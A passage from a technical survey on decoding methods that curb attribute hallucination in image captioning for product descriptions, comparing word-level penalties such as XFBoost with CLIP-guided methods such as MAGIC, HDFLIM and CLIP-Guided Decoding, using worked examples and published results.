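| cotton | 1.00 | 0.72 | both | cotton | cotton |
| nylon | 0.72 | 1.00 | both | nylon | nylon |
| pima | 0.64 | 0.41 | cotton | none | cotton |
| polyamide | 0.38 | 0.66 | nylon | none | nylon |
| soft | 0.46 | 0.35 | none | none | none |

With a threshold of 0.5, "cotton" and "nylon" each match both entries, so the rule can't distinguish the right fabric from the wrong one. A threshold of 0.8 separates them but misses "pima", which should be rewarded, and "polyamide", which should be penalised. No value in between works either, because the threshold has to be above 0.72 to keep the two fabrics apart and below 0.64 to catch "pima".

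Assigning each candidate word only to its nearest entry keeps "nylon" from counting as a cotton word, because "nylon" is always closer to itself than to "cotton", however similar the two vectors are. The method still needs a minimum similarity, or "soft" would count as a cotton word.

Nearest-entry matching can still go wrong with words that aren't in the vocabulary. If a shop's price class contains "cheap" and "expensive", and the vector for "inexpensive" is closer to "expensive", the rule matches "inexpensive" to its opposite.

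A fixed minimum also treats common and rare words differently. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) found that cosine understates the similarity of frequent words compared with human ratings. In two of its regressions, doubling a word's frequency lowered the cosine by 0.011 and 0.02. These small effects add up because some words are hundreds of times as frequent as others.

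### Separating the rivals

The word vectors themselves can be changed, as Mrkšić and colleagues did for a system that tracks what a user wants from a restaurant or tourist guide. They treated all values of the same property as antonyms, such as "Chinese" and "Indian" for food, and pushed their vectors apart, aiming for a cosine of zero or below. They also pulled known synonyms together and tried to preserve the other relations between words. Adjusting the vectors took less than two minutes on a laptop.

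The "slots" that Mrkšić and colleagues use are equivalent to attribute classes, so their method would suit XFBoost well. Their system counted every word within a certain distance of a value as another way of saying it, and they chose that distance by testing several on held-out dialogues. Compared with the original GloVe vectors, tracking scores rose from 72.5 to 73.4 for restaurants and from 60.9 to 62.8 for tourist information. These gains are modest and required lists of synonyms, as well as labelled data for setting the distance.

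A trained classifier can replace the threshold. Tosun, Ezerceli and colleagues (2026) used one in *Beyond Cosine Similarity* to build a Turkish thesaurus from 15 million terms, because raising the cosine cutoff often failed to keep opposites out. Their classifier labels a pair of words as synonyms, antonyms or co-hyponyms, with an average F1 of 0.90 across the three classes. They accept two words as synonyms only if the classifier's confidence is above 0.70, and discard a pair if reversing the word order changes the label from synonym to antonym. Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied about 827,000 of the 843,000 labelled pairs, for $65, so the F1 score probably measures agreement with Gemini as much as correctness.

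For a shop with 50 materials, a handwritten list of synonyms is probably better than any of this. It would have a few hundred entries, and someone who knows fabrics could check them in an afternoon.

All of these methods compare words out of context, so the shop can match every token in the model's vocabulary in advance, and the decoding rule only has to look up the result. The remaining failures depend on the surrounding text, and fixing them takes extra computation while the model writes.

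### Words split into several tokens

*Example: "A relaxed tee in soft polyester."*

Tewel, Shalev and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem with *ZeroCap*, a captioning method that uses CLIP to steer GPT-2 towards text that matches an image. GPT-2 writes "zebra" as "zeb" followed by "ra". ZeroCap scored each candidate together with the sentence so far, but a sentence that stops at "zeb" doesn't yet mention a zebra. The system therefore didn't pick "zeb", and its captions described zebras as striped animals.

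An attribute penalty can miss a false word in the same way. Suppose the extractor has predicted cotton, and the model writes "polyester" as "poly" and "ester". "Poly" isn't a material, so its multiplier is 1. At the next step, the likely continuations are "ester" and "amide". Both complete the name of a wrong fabric, so both are penalised, and renormalising cancels the penalty. The model still writes "polyester". A matcher that checks only the current token also misses the error, because "ester" on its own is a type of chemical compound.

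The repair is to look ahead to whole words. The correct multiplier for a word piece $s$ is the average multiplier of the words it can begin, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\delta(s) = \sum_w p(w \mid t, s)\, \delta(w)$$

If "poly" can only lead to wrong fabrics and $\mu$ is 0.5, its multiplier is 0.5, and the penalty applies before a wrong word is complete. If the extractor has predicted polyester, and "poly" leads to "polyester" 60 per cent of the time and "polyamide" 40 per cent, the multiplier is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.1.

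The formula needs word probabilities, but the model supplies token probabilities. *Transducing Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Kiegeland et al., 2026) shows how to get the first from the second without retraining, by adding up the probabilities of all the token sequences that produce a given word. An exact answer isn't always possible, because where a word ends can depend on what follows. A comma, for example, usually ends a word, but not in the middle of a number. For one standard definition of a word, there are infinitely many cases to add up. The method therefore drops unlikely sequences, and keeping more of them makes the result more accurate but slower to compute. At the strictest settings, some models couldn't finish all ten test paragraphs.

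An attribute penalty needs much less than this, since it only has to track the tokens of words in its own vocabulary. Tewel and colleagues used an even simpler fix, beam search, which keeps "zeb" as a candidate long enough for "ra" to follow. With five beams and 512 candidates, generation took three seconds on a single graphics card, and the time grows in proportion to both numbers. Beam search would help against "polyester" only if the beam scores used the adjusted values before renormalising, because otherwise the penalty would cancel out as before.

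### Penalties that come too late

A whole word can cause the same trouble if it leads to a false word later. In *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025), Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues describe a model that is not allowed to use words longer than five letters. It writes "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, and then has no good way to continue.

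For the T-shirt, suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model is equally likely to write "soft" or "water-resistant" before the fabric. After "soft" it writes "cotton" 80 per cent of the time and "nylon" 20 per cent. After "water-resistant" it writes "cotton" 10 per cent of the time and "nylon" 90 per cent. The extractor has predicted cotton, and $\mu$ is 0.5. The table compares the usual rule, which renormalises at every step, with one that applies the same multipliers to complete phrases and renormalises once.

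| Phrase | Original | Renormalised at every step | Renormalised once |
|---|---|---|---|
| soft cotton | 40% | 46.2% | 63.2% |
| soft nylon | 10% | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| water-resistant cotton | 5% | 12.5% | 7.9% |
| water-resistant nylon | 45% | 37.5% | 23.7% |

Without a penalty, the chance of "nylon" is 55 per cent. The usual rule reduces it to 41 per cent, while the same multipliers applied to whole phrases reduce it to 29 per cent. The usual rule has less effect because most of the probability is already on "nylon" after "water-resistant", so renormalising restores much of the probability the penalty removed.

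The adjusted values after a given beginning add up to

$$Z = \sum_v \delta(v)\, p(v \mid t)$$

$Z$ is 1.3 after "soft" and 0.6 after "water-resistant". Dividing by $Z$ at each step favours beginnings that lead to conflicts, because their $Z$ is smaller. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) derives the corresponding factor for strict rules, which remove forbidden tokens completely, and warns that it can steer a model towards locally easy beginnings instead of correct answers. *AdapTrack* (2025) states the goal for strict rules that any two complete texts that obey the rule should have the same relative probability as in the original model.

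$Z$ can also correct the distortion. Lipkin and colleagues generate several versions of a text in parallel and weight each by its $Z$, so that versions with a low $Z$ tend to be dropped and those with a higher $Z$ copied. In the T-shirt example, weighting by 1.3 and 0.6 restores the last column of the table exactly on average. Producing one description this way takes as much computation as generating several texts.

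*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds lookahead to this approach. A small statistical model, trained to imitate the language model, estimates how likely each partial text is to lead to an acceptable ending. On a task where Llama 3.1 had to write function calls in a fixed format, generating 16 versions in parallel gave 71.6 per cent correct answers with lookahead and 69.7 per cent without it. Each token took 3 to 10 times as long as in ordinary generation, depending on the size of the small model. With only one version of each text, lookahead lowered accuracy on database queries from 59.8 to 56.2 per cent.

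Both teams tested strict rules, mostly on text with an exact format such as database queries, so their gains may not carry over to soft penalties on product descriptions. A simpler option for a shop might be to add "water-resistant" to the list of words that suggest nylon, although this would also penalise the term when a cotton jacket has a waterproof coating.

### Negation

*Example: "A relaxed tee with no collar."*

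If the extractor predicts a crew neck, the rule treats "collar" as a competing neckline and penalises it even in the true statement "no collar". For a polo shirt, the extractor predicts a collar, so the rule rewards "collar" even after "no", which makes a false statement more likely.

Part of this is easy to fix in English, because "no" and "without" usually come before the word they negate. The rule can check the previous few words and reverse the score if it finds either one. But this can reverse the score for words that aren't negated, such as "sleeves" in "no collar, short sleeves". It also misses the negation in "collar-free", which comes after "collar".

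Matching whole phrases handles these cases better. The system lets the model finish the phrase, compares its meaning with the attribute, and then decides whether to keep the first word. The model must generate a few extra tokens for every candidate the system checks, and the comparison can't be another cosine similarity. In a test reported in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025), an answer and its negation had the second-highest similarity of the sentence pairs compared. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) similarly found that, in every model tested, swapping in an antonym or adding a negation moved the sentence vector less than expected, perhaps because nearly all the words stayed the same. Phrase matching therefore needs a classifier trained to recognise contradictions, which adds another model and another source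 of errors.

### Attributes of another object

*Example: "A white cotton tee, shown with black nylon shorts."*

If the extractor predicts "cotton" and "white" for the whole image, the rule lowers the probability of "nylon" and "black", even though both words correctly describe the shorts. It could also introduce a new error by pushing the model towards "white cotton shorts".

The obvious fix is to find each garment in the photo and predict its attributes separately. This requires an object detector and one run of the extractor per garment, and the extractor has to work from smaller crops. The decoding rule also needs a way to match each word to the garment it describes. English adjectives come before the noun, so the model has to generate "nylon" before "shorts". Phrase matching can solve this too, with the same drawback as for negation.

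A shop may only need to apply the penalty while the caption describes the product in the title, and can switch it off after phrases like "shown with". False claims about accompanying items, such as the shorts, would then go uncorrected, but customers presumably care less about those.

### Mixed values

*Example: "A relaxed tee in a soft cotton and nylon blend."*

As with the navy stripes on a white shirt, an extractor that gives only one value per class makes a true word look false, and better word matching can't fix this.

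A multi-label extractor gives each value its own probability, and the probabilities don't have to add up to one. For a cotton-nylon blend, it might output 0.9 for cotton, 0.6 for nylon and 0.02 for silk. If the rule penalises only values below 0.1, it penalises "silk" but not "nylon".

Allowing multiple labels per attribute weakens the penalty. With a single label, evidence for cotton was automatically evidence against nylon, but now the extractor has to rule out nylon separately. If it gives nylon a probability of 0.2 on a pure cotton shirt, the false word "nylon" goes unpenalised. Someone also has to choose the cutoff, possibly a different one for each value. It makes sense to keep a single label for sleeve length and use multiple labels for materials and colours. For blends, the label sewn into the shirt is still a better source than any image model.

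### Words with two senses

*Example: "A white tee printed with an orange slice."*

If the extractor predicts "white", the rule penalises "orange" as a different colour, even when the word refers to the fruit. Such words aren't rare. *Colourful Language* (2013) counts the senses of colour terms in WordNet, a large dictionary database, and calls the terms "fairly ambiguous".

A standard word vector mixes all the senses of a word. Assigning each word to one meaning doesn't solve this, because it discards the others. Tosun and colleagues had to do this in their thesaurus. The Turkish word *yüz*, for example, means both "face" and "hundred", but their method keeps only the meaning that shares the most synonyms with the word.

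Vectors that take the surrounding text into account can in principle separate the senses of an ambiguous word. But when the model is about to write "orange", the text so far is only "A white tee printed with an", which could continue with "orange slice" (the fruit) or "orange logo" (the colour). The system would have to write the next word or two before deciding. To save time, it could do this only for a short list of ambiguous words. Exempting those words from the penalty would be faster still, but then "an orange tee" would also go unpenalised for a white shirt.

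## MAGIC: scoring each candidate word against the image

XFBoost can evaluate only the words it can match to a list of attributes. *Language Models Can See* (Su, Lan and colleagues, 2022) introduced MAGIC, which needs no such list. MAGIC adds each candidate word to the text so far and uses CLIP to measure how well the result fits the picture.

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web to produce similar vectors for a picture and its caption. The cosine between the vectors therefore measures how well an image and a text match. This works for any phrase, including "cap sleeves", which the sleeve labels in XFBoost's training data don't cover. The text encoder also encodes the words before the candidate, so MAGIC needs no threshold for deciding which words compete.

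GPT-2 generates the caption, after Su and colleagues fine-tuned it on captions without the pictures. It never receives the photo, so on its own it would choose between "cotton" and "nylon" based only on which word is more likely to follow the preceding text. All the visual information comes from CLIP during decoding.

### The formula

At each step MAGIC takes the top-k candidates and picks the word $w$ with the highest total

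$$(1-\alpha)\,p(w \mid t) \;-\; \alpha \max_j s(w, t_j) \;+\; \beta f(w)$$

The first term is GPT-2's probability for the word after the text $t$. The second is a repetition penalty, based on the highest cosine similarity between GPT-2's internal vector for the candidate and its vectors for the earlier tokens $t_j$. The third is the image score:

$$f(w) = \frac{e^{c(w)}}{\sum_v e^{c(v)}}$$

Here $c(w)$ is CLIP's similarity between the image and the text with $w$ added, and the sum runs over the k candidates. For MS-COCO, a standard dataset of everyday photos with human-written captions, Su and colleagues used k = 45, α = 0.1 and β = 2.0.

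With these settings, GPT-2's probability can contribute at most 0.9 to the total, while the image score can contribute up to 2. A candidate whose image score is more than 0.45 above another's therefore ranks higher whatever probabilities GPT-2 gave them, unless the small repetition penalty reverses the order. In such cases, only the restriction to 45 candidates protects fluency.

The paper's appendix varies one setting at a time on MS-COCO. Scores peaked at k = 45 and were lower from k = 50. They were also lower for k up to 40, probably because the right word was often missing from a shorter list. Raising β from 0 to 0.5 improved scores considerably, but they changed little up to 2.0 and declined from 2.5. The scores were CIDEr and ROUGE-L, which both measure overlap with reference captions, so a lower score could mean that the captions were less fluent, less accurate or both.

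MAGIC has no explicit penalty for words that conflict with the image. But it always picks the candidate with the highest total score, so only the differences between scores matter. If "cotton" and "nylon" are the only candidates, a bonus for "cotton" has the same effect as an equal penalty on "nylon".

### Some word always gets the bonus

The candidates' image scores come from a softmax, so they always add up to one and depend only on the differences between the CLIP cosines. Suppose that for a cotton shirt, CLIP gives "cotton" a cosine of 0.27, "nylon" 0.25 and "polyester" 0.24. For a linen shirt, all three cosines might be 0.10 lower, a sign that none of these fabrics fits. The softmax discards that information, so "cotton" gets the same bonus for both shirts.

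The same thing happens when the choice has nothing to do with the picture. If the candidates are "in", "with" and "and", one of them still gets the highest image score. XFBoost would leave all three alone. MAGIC also scores unfinished text, so it has the same difficulty as ZeroCap with word pieces like "zeb".

### How far apart the scores are

The strength of the bonus depends on how much the cosines are scaled before the softmax, which the formula doesn't specify. Without scaling, cosines of 0.27 and 0.25 give a ratio of only $e^{0.02} \approx 1.02$ between the two image scores, so CLIP's preference for "cotton" nearly disappears. The code for OpenAI's *CLIP* multiplies the cosines by 100 before the softmax, which raises the ratio to $e^{2} \approx 7.4$.

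The table shows what this does to the T-shirt description, with k reduced to 3 and the repetition penalty left out. The probabilities and cosines are invented.

| Candidate | GPT-2 probability | Cosine | Image score, raw cosines | Total | Image score, cosines × 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cotton | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.96 |
| nylon | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.11 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
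| polyester | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.26 |

With raw cosines MAGIC writes "nylon", and with scaled ones it writes "cotton" by a wide margin.

The gap is even larger with 45 candidates. If one has a cosine of 0.27 and the other 44 have 0.25, the raw version can overturn a lead of only 0.1 percentage points in GPT-2's probability, while the scaled version can overturn a lead of about 28 points.

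Su and colleagues write the similarity as a plain dot product of the two vectors, with no scaling factor. The instructions released with their code give the CLIP version (ViT-B/32) and repeat the values of k, α and β, but don't mention a scale either. It is very unlikely that they used raw cosines, because at β = 0.5 even a cosine lead of 0.10 would overturn a probability lead of only about 0.1 points, which could hardly explain the large gain in the sweep. The experiments probably used CLIP's usual factor, though the vectors may instead have been longer than one, which would make their dot product larger than the cosine. Anyone reimplementing MAGIC from the formula alone could easily end up with a method in which the image has almost no effect on the caption.

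### What the experiments measured

The main results use CIDEr, which compares a caption with human references and gives more weight to phrases that are rare across the dataset. On MS-COCO, MAGIC scored 49.3, compared with 34.5 for ZeroCap using the same fine-tuned GPT-2 and 7.7 for GPT-2 without the image score. MAGIC was also about 27 times as fast as ZeroCap, which repeatedly optimises GPT-2's internal state before each word. Scoring the candidates with CLIP made MAGIC roughly half as fast as decoding without the image.

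This was a strong result in 2022 for a system that had never trained on captioned pictures, though systems trained on them had already reached 133.

The baseline couldn't see the photo, so its captions were mostly about something else. The increase from 7.7 to 49.3 therefore shows that CLIP can supply the content of a caption, but not that it can correct attribute errors, such as "nylon" for "cotton", in a captioner that already has the image. Su and colleagues note that their rule could be added to such a model, but leave this to future work.

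Part of MAGIC's score also comes from imitating the style of the reference captions. Its CIDEr on MS-COCO was only 18.3 when GPT-2 was trained on captions from a different dataset, Flickr30k.

Su and colleagues didn't measure a hallucination rate, although CHAIR had been available for four years. They show an example in which ZeroCap mentions a school bus that isn't in the photo, while MAGIC correctly describes a street sign.

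MAGIC's only human ratings come from a different task, writing five-sentence stories. CLIP found an image related to each story title, and MAGIC used that image to guide the text. Five raters scored 200 items from 1 to 5. Fluency was 3.76 with the image score and 3.72 without it, and relevance to the image was 2.40 with it and 2.07 without. The gain in relevance was statistically significant and fairly large, given that stories written by people scored only 2.59. But the story experiment used k = 5 and β = 0.15, which is much gentler guidance than the β = 2.0 used for captions, so the image score may still reduce fluency in captions.

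Text can also be relevant to an image without being accurate. For the title "Ice Cream Tasting", the image apparently showed ice creams labelled vanilla, strawberry and chocolate, but MAGIC's story mentioned strawberry, chocolate and orange. Su and colleagues present the story as a success, and it is relevant to the image, but one of its three flavours is wrong.

### Which attribute belongs to which object

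CLIP has a more specific weakness with binding, which means linking each attribute to the right object when a picture contains several. A scorer that checks only whether white, black, cotton and nylon occur somewhere in the picture would give the same score to "A white cotton tee, shown with black nylon shorts" and "A black nylon tee, shown with white cotton shorts".

In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested whether models match attributes to the right objects. They used 28,748 pairs of captions, each with a photo. One caption was correct and the other had its attributes swapped, so that a crouched cat and an open door became an open cat and a crouched door. CLIP picked the correct caption 62 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. This score may overstate CLIP's ability, because a model can reject "open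 cat" without using the picture. BLIP, another vision-language model, reached 88 per cent, so not all models that compare text with images share the weakness.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues trace the problem to CLIP's training task, which is to find the right caption for a picture among many. If only one caption mentions a jacket, a sky and the colours black and blue, the model can find it without encoding which of the two objects is black. As evidence, they shuffled the words of the captions or the patches of the images in standard retrieval tests, and most models did only slightly worse.

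MAGIC can give a bonus to an attribute of one object in the description of another. If the photo shows a cotton shirt with nylon shorts, "nylon" can score well after "A relaxed tee in soft" because the picture does contain nylon. XFBoost has the opposite problem, since it penalises "nylon" even where the text is about the shorts.

Newer models of this type still have the weakness. *Auto-Comp* (Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki, 2026) tested 20 versions of CLIP and its successor SigLIP on generated pictures of everyday objects. SigLIP did better than CLIP, but every model had trouble matching colours to objects. This was harder in realistic scenes than on plain white backgrounds, so product photos with plain backgrounds should be less affected. The models also often wrongly chose captions that repeated a colour or an object, the equivalent of calling both the shirt and the shorts white. Testing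 only swapped attributes would miss this error, which seems at least as likely in a real caption.

CLIP's vectors do contain the missing information. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, found that the vector for a scene with two objects is roughly the sum of a vector for each object. A small classifier trained on the image vectors identified which objects were present with 96 to 99 per cent accuracy on three sets of synthetic images. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) had already traced the failure to the comparison between image and text, which is all that MAGIC uses. Uselis and colleagues explain that CLIP learns each combination, such as "red cube", more or less separately instead of by a general rule, so nothing makes its two encoders agree on combinations that were missing from the training data.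 Models they trained from scratch on enough synthetic scenes did learn a general rule, so the failure isn't inherent in comparing two vectors.

Better training and higher-resolution images can both improve CLIP's binding. Yuksekgonul and colleagues improved it by retraining CLIP to distinguish correct captions from ones with rearranged words. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests this retrained model, NegCLIP, on objects and relations. On the most complex scenes, an ordinary open version of CLIP scored 35 per cent when it judged the parts separately and 18 per cent when it judged them together. NegCLIP scored 33 and 28 per cent. The smaller gap is encouraging, although the test didn't isolate attributes. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026), raising CLIP's input resolution from 224 to 336 pixels improved a measure of binding on every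 dataset, though on some by less than one percentage point. A shop could therefore improve MAGIC by replacing the scorer without changing the decoding rule.

### CLIP-weighted word choice in 2026

HDFLIM, a captioner that Dalvi and Honavar (2026) describe in *Hyperdimensional Cross-Modal Alignment of Frozen Language and Image Models*, still scores individual candidates much as MAGIC does. Unlike MAGIC's GPT-2, its word predictor already uses the image. During training, HDFLIM builds a memory of which images and preceding words led to each next token. It then looks up the current image and text in that memory and adds a small contribution from the language model Qwen3-4B. To choose a token, it takes a weighted average of the resulting probabilities and normalised CLIP scores, with a default weight of 0.5 on CLIP.

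HDFLIM multiplies CLIP's cosines by only 2 before the softmax, so cosines of 0.27 and 0.25 give probabilities with a ratio of 1.04. This small difference can still decide which word is chosen, because HDFLIM computes its own probabilities from scores between 0 and 1.15, which makes its most likely candidate at most $e^{1.15} \approx 3.2$ times as probable as its least likely one. The same difference would be negligible next to the probabilities of an ordinary language model.

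Dalvi and Honavar tested different values of the weight on MS-COCO. In this table, SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations in a caption with those in the references, and CLIP-S is a rescaled CLIP similarity between the caption and the image.

| Weight on CLIP | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | SPICE | CLIP-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 26.8 | 8.4 | 59.2 |
| 0.25 | 7.7 | 42.5 | 11.0 | 70.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 43.3 | 11.3 | 74.8 |
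| 0.75 | 2.1 | 35.3 | 9.5 | 77.1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 25.0 | 8.0 | 77.5 |

This is better evidence than MAGIC's comparison with a model that had no access to the image, because a moderate weight on CLIP clearly helped HDFLIM, which already had the image. However, HDFLIM makes weak use of the image. Its best CIDEr in the paper is 49.2, about the same as MAGIC's, while a version of the vision-language model Qwen2-VL fine-tuned on MS-COCO reached 137.5.

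Above a weight of 0.5, CLIP-S kept rising while the other three measures fell. At a weight of 1, the captions shared almost no four-word sequences with the references, and SPICE was lower than with no CLIP guidance. CLIP-S can't detect this kind of damage because the decoding rule selects words that score highly on nearly the same measure.

The differences are even larger in the comparison with other systems. ConZIC, which repeatedly revises a caption to raise its CLIP similarity, had a CLIP-S of 99.0 and ZeroCap had 87.0, compared with 78.6 for the fine-tuned Qwen2-VL. But Qwen2-VL had a SPICE score of 24.2, against 5.0 for ConZIC and 5.5 for ZeroCap. Dalvi and Honavar describe both CLIP-guided systems as prone to hallucination, though they don't report a hallucination rate for any system, including their own.

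## CLIP-Guided Decoding: scoring whole sentences instead of words

MAGIC uses CLIP to score unfinished sentences. Deng, Chen and Hooi (2024), in *Seeing is Believing*, argue against judging text this early, because a single token often means too little to be true or false. After "A relaxed tee in", the word "soft" could lead to cotton or nylon, and "poly" isn't yet the name of any fabric. Their method, CLIP-Guided Decoding, has the captioning model complete several candidate sentences, compares them with the image, and continues from the best ones.

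### Errors late in the text

Deng and colleagues first had three vision-language models (InstructBLIP, mPLUG-Owl2 and LLaVA-1.5) describe 1,000 images from MS-COCO and 1,000 from NoCaps, chosen for kinds of object that MS-COCO lacks. They counted a sentence as false if it named an object that was in neither the dataset's labels nor its reference captions. In all three models, later sentences were false more often.

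Early mistakes could explain this, since a false mention of a table may lead to a false mention of plates on it. Deng and colleagues therefore also counted only the first false sentence in each caption, and divided the count at each sentence position by the number of captions that reached it. The rate was still higher for later sentences. Captions with an earlier error stay in the total but can't be counted again, which lowers the rate for later sentences, so the evidence is stronger than it looks. However, the check misses earlier errors other than invented objects, such as a wrong colour.

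Early errors do contribute, though. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) reports that removing absent objects from the second sentence made them less likely in later sentences. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) suggest that models also hallucinate because they run out of things they can recognise but keep writing. Hallucinations came earlier when they cropped images to about a third of their area, or put two sentences of description in the prompt and asked for other details. If they are right, a long description of a plain T-shirt on a white background would be prone to hallucinations.

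### Which score detects a false sentence

A decoder choosing between sentences needs a score that tends to be higher for true ones. Deng and colleagues compared two candidates: the captioning model's own likelihood (its average log-probability per token) and the CLIP cosine similarity between sentence and image. They measured each by AUROC, the probability that a random true sentence scores higher than a random false one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Likelihood distinguished true sentences from false ones poorly, and did worse later in the text. CLIP was generally better, and its advantage was largest in the late sentences, where errors were most common.

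For *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2025) collected human judgements of sentences written by a wider range of models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their results for likelihood were similar, with Llama 4 giving false sentences a higher likelihood than true ones even when it had the right image. But their results for CLIP were much worse. TripletCLIP, a version trained to notice how words combine, averaged an AUROC of 52, barely above chance.

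Newer models make subtler mistakes, which explains part of the difference but not all of it, because TripletCLIP scored only 51 on captions from ShareGPT, an older model with errors in more than a quarter of its sentences. The two studies also used different versions of CLIP. Deng and colleagues' labels cover only absent objects, while Saito and colleagues counted any false detail, and attributes were the most common type of error for many models. Most likely, CLIP can often tell when an object is missing but is much less reliable about an object's properties, as its trouble with binding suggests.

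### The algorithm

CLIP-Guided Decoding works like beam search, with sentences in place of tokens. It keeps up to N partial descriptions. For each one, the captioning model samples M possible next sentences, and the decoder scores all the resulting texts and keeps the best N. When every text is complete, it returns the one with the highest score. The score of a text $c$ with sentences $s_1, \dots, s_t$ is

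$$F(c) = (1-\alpha)\,\ell(c) + \alpha\,\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \cos(\text{image}, s_i)$$

where $\ell(c)$ is the average log-probability per token of the whole text so far. By default N and M are both 3 and α is 0.99. At the start there is only one beginning, the empty text, so the model samples three first sentences and the decoder keeps all of them. Selection begins with the second sentence, when there are nine candidates.

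Suppose two of the first sentences differ only in the fabric (the numbers are invented):

| Sentence | Average log-probability | CLIP cosine | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A relaxed tee in soft cotton. | −1.07 | 0.262 | 0.2487 |
| A relaxed tee in soft nylon. | −1.00 | 0.260 | 0.2474 |

With seven tokens per sentence, counting the full stop, the nylon sentence is about 1.6 times as likely as the cotton one under the captioning model. The cotton sentence still scores higher overall, and a CLIP lead of just over 0.0007 would have been enough. The CLIP score therefore determines almost every choice of this kind, and an equally slight lead for nylon would make the false sentence win.

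That preference also has less effect as the text grows, because the score is the average over all sentences. Suppose the next sentence has a cosine of 0.240 in the cotton text and 0.260 in the nylon text. The averages are then 0.251 and 0.260, so the nylon text scores higher because of a sentence that may not mention fabric.

A true sentence also has to be among the samples. Deng and colleagues sample at a temperature of 0.2, which multiplies the logits by five before the softmax, concentrating the probability on the most likely words. If the model originally gives "nylon" 50 per cent, "cotton" 30 and "polyester" 20, the chance of "cotton" drops to 7 per cent. Three samples would then include "cotton" only about one time in five. A low temperature keeps the text fluent, but it gives CLIP few different sentences to score. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language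 Models*, which selects sentences with a trained classifier instead of CLIP, reports limited gains from sampling and lists too little variety among the samples as one possible reason.

### Fewer absent objects

Deng and colleagues ran their main tests three times, using 500 images per dataset in each run and SigLIP as the scorer. The table compares their method with greedy decoding. CHAIR$_s$ is the percentage of captions that mention an object that isn't in the image, and CHAIR$_i$ is the percentage of all object mentions that refer to such objects.

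| Model | Images | CHAIR$_s$, greedy | CHAIR$_s$, guided | CHAIR$_i$, greedy | CHAIR$_i$, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | MS-COCO | 44.7 | 29.7 | 13.1 | 8.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | NoCaps, familiar objects | 46.1 | 33.3 | 12.2 | 7.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | NoCaps, new objects | 40.2 | 28.8 | 14.2 | 9.0 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | NoCaps, new objects | 36.4 | 26.6 | 12.4 | 8.4 |
| InstructBLIP | NoCaps, new objects | 51.3 | 42.0 | 17.3 | 11.6 |

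These are large improvements, and the captions lose little correct detail. On MS-COCO, LLaVA-1.5's captions shrank from 80 to 77 words on average, and the share of real objects they mentioned fell from 81.3 to 79.0 per cent. For the other two models, that share fell by between one and two percentage points.

Overlap with the reference captions rose slightly, whereas XFBoost had lowered it. LLaVA-1.5's BLEU-4 rose from 5.1 to 5.4 and its SPICE from 18.5 to 19.4, and both measures also rose for the other models. Neither measures fluency directly, but there is no sign that it got worse.

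The experiments don't show that the method reduces false attributes, because CHAIR checks only objects. SPICE includes attributes, but it combines them with objects and relations, so naming objects more accurately could alone explain the increase in SPICE.

Deng and colleagues also removed each half of the score in turn. Without CLIP, 45.1 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's MS-COCO captions contained an absent object, about the same as with greedy decoding. Removing likelihood instead gave 29.5 per cent, slightly lower than with the full score, although on NoCaps it raised the figure by about one point. Likelihood therefore contributes little to the selection, and the fluency must come mainly from how the model samples its sentences.

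In another test, they replaced SigLIP with the version of CLIP that LLaVA-1.5 already uses as its image encoder. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object was 32.8 per cent, still far below the 44.7 per cent with greedy decoding. So LLaVA-1.5, like MAnTiS, was not making full use of the image.

### Compared with penalising words

A word penalty can push a model towards a word that fits the image but not the sentence. CLIP-Guided Decoding avoids this because it only chooses among sentences the model generated. It also avoids the problem with word pieces and can catch some errors that a word penalty would catch too late. The decoder compares "water-resistant nylon" and "soft cotton" as complete phrases, so it can reject both words of the wrong one together.

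CLIP-Guided Decoding can't correct one wrong word without replacing the whole sentence. Suppose the candidates are "A relaxed tee in soft nylon with a ribbed neckline and a chest pocket" and "A relaxed tee in soft cotton", and only the first one's fabric is wrong. The decoder must either accept the false fabric or lose the neckline and the pocket. A penalty on "nylon" could have corrected the fabric and kept the other details.

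CLIP may well score the longer sentence higher. In *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026) added one false object or relation to short, correct descriptions of MS-COCO images. CLIP scored the correct description higher only 34 per cent of the time.

Scoring parts of the sentence separately might help. *Do Vision Encoders Truly Explain Object Hallucination?* (2025) averages the CLIP score of the whole sentence with the scores of its individual nouns. This would give "nylon" in "soft nylon" its own score, but not "white" in "white tee", because "white" is an adjective. The method could be extended to score phrases such as "white tee".

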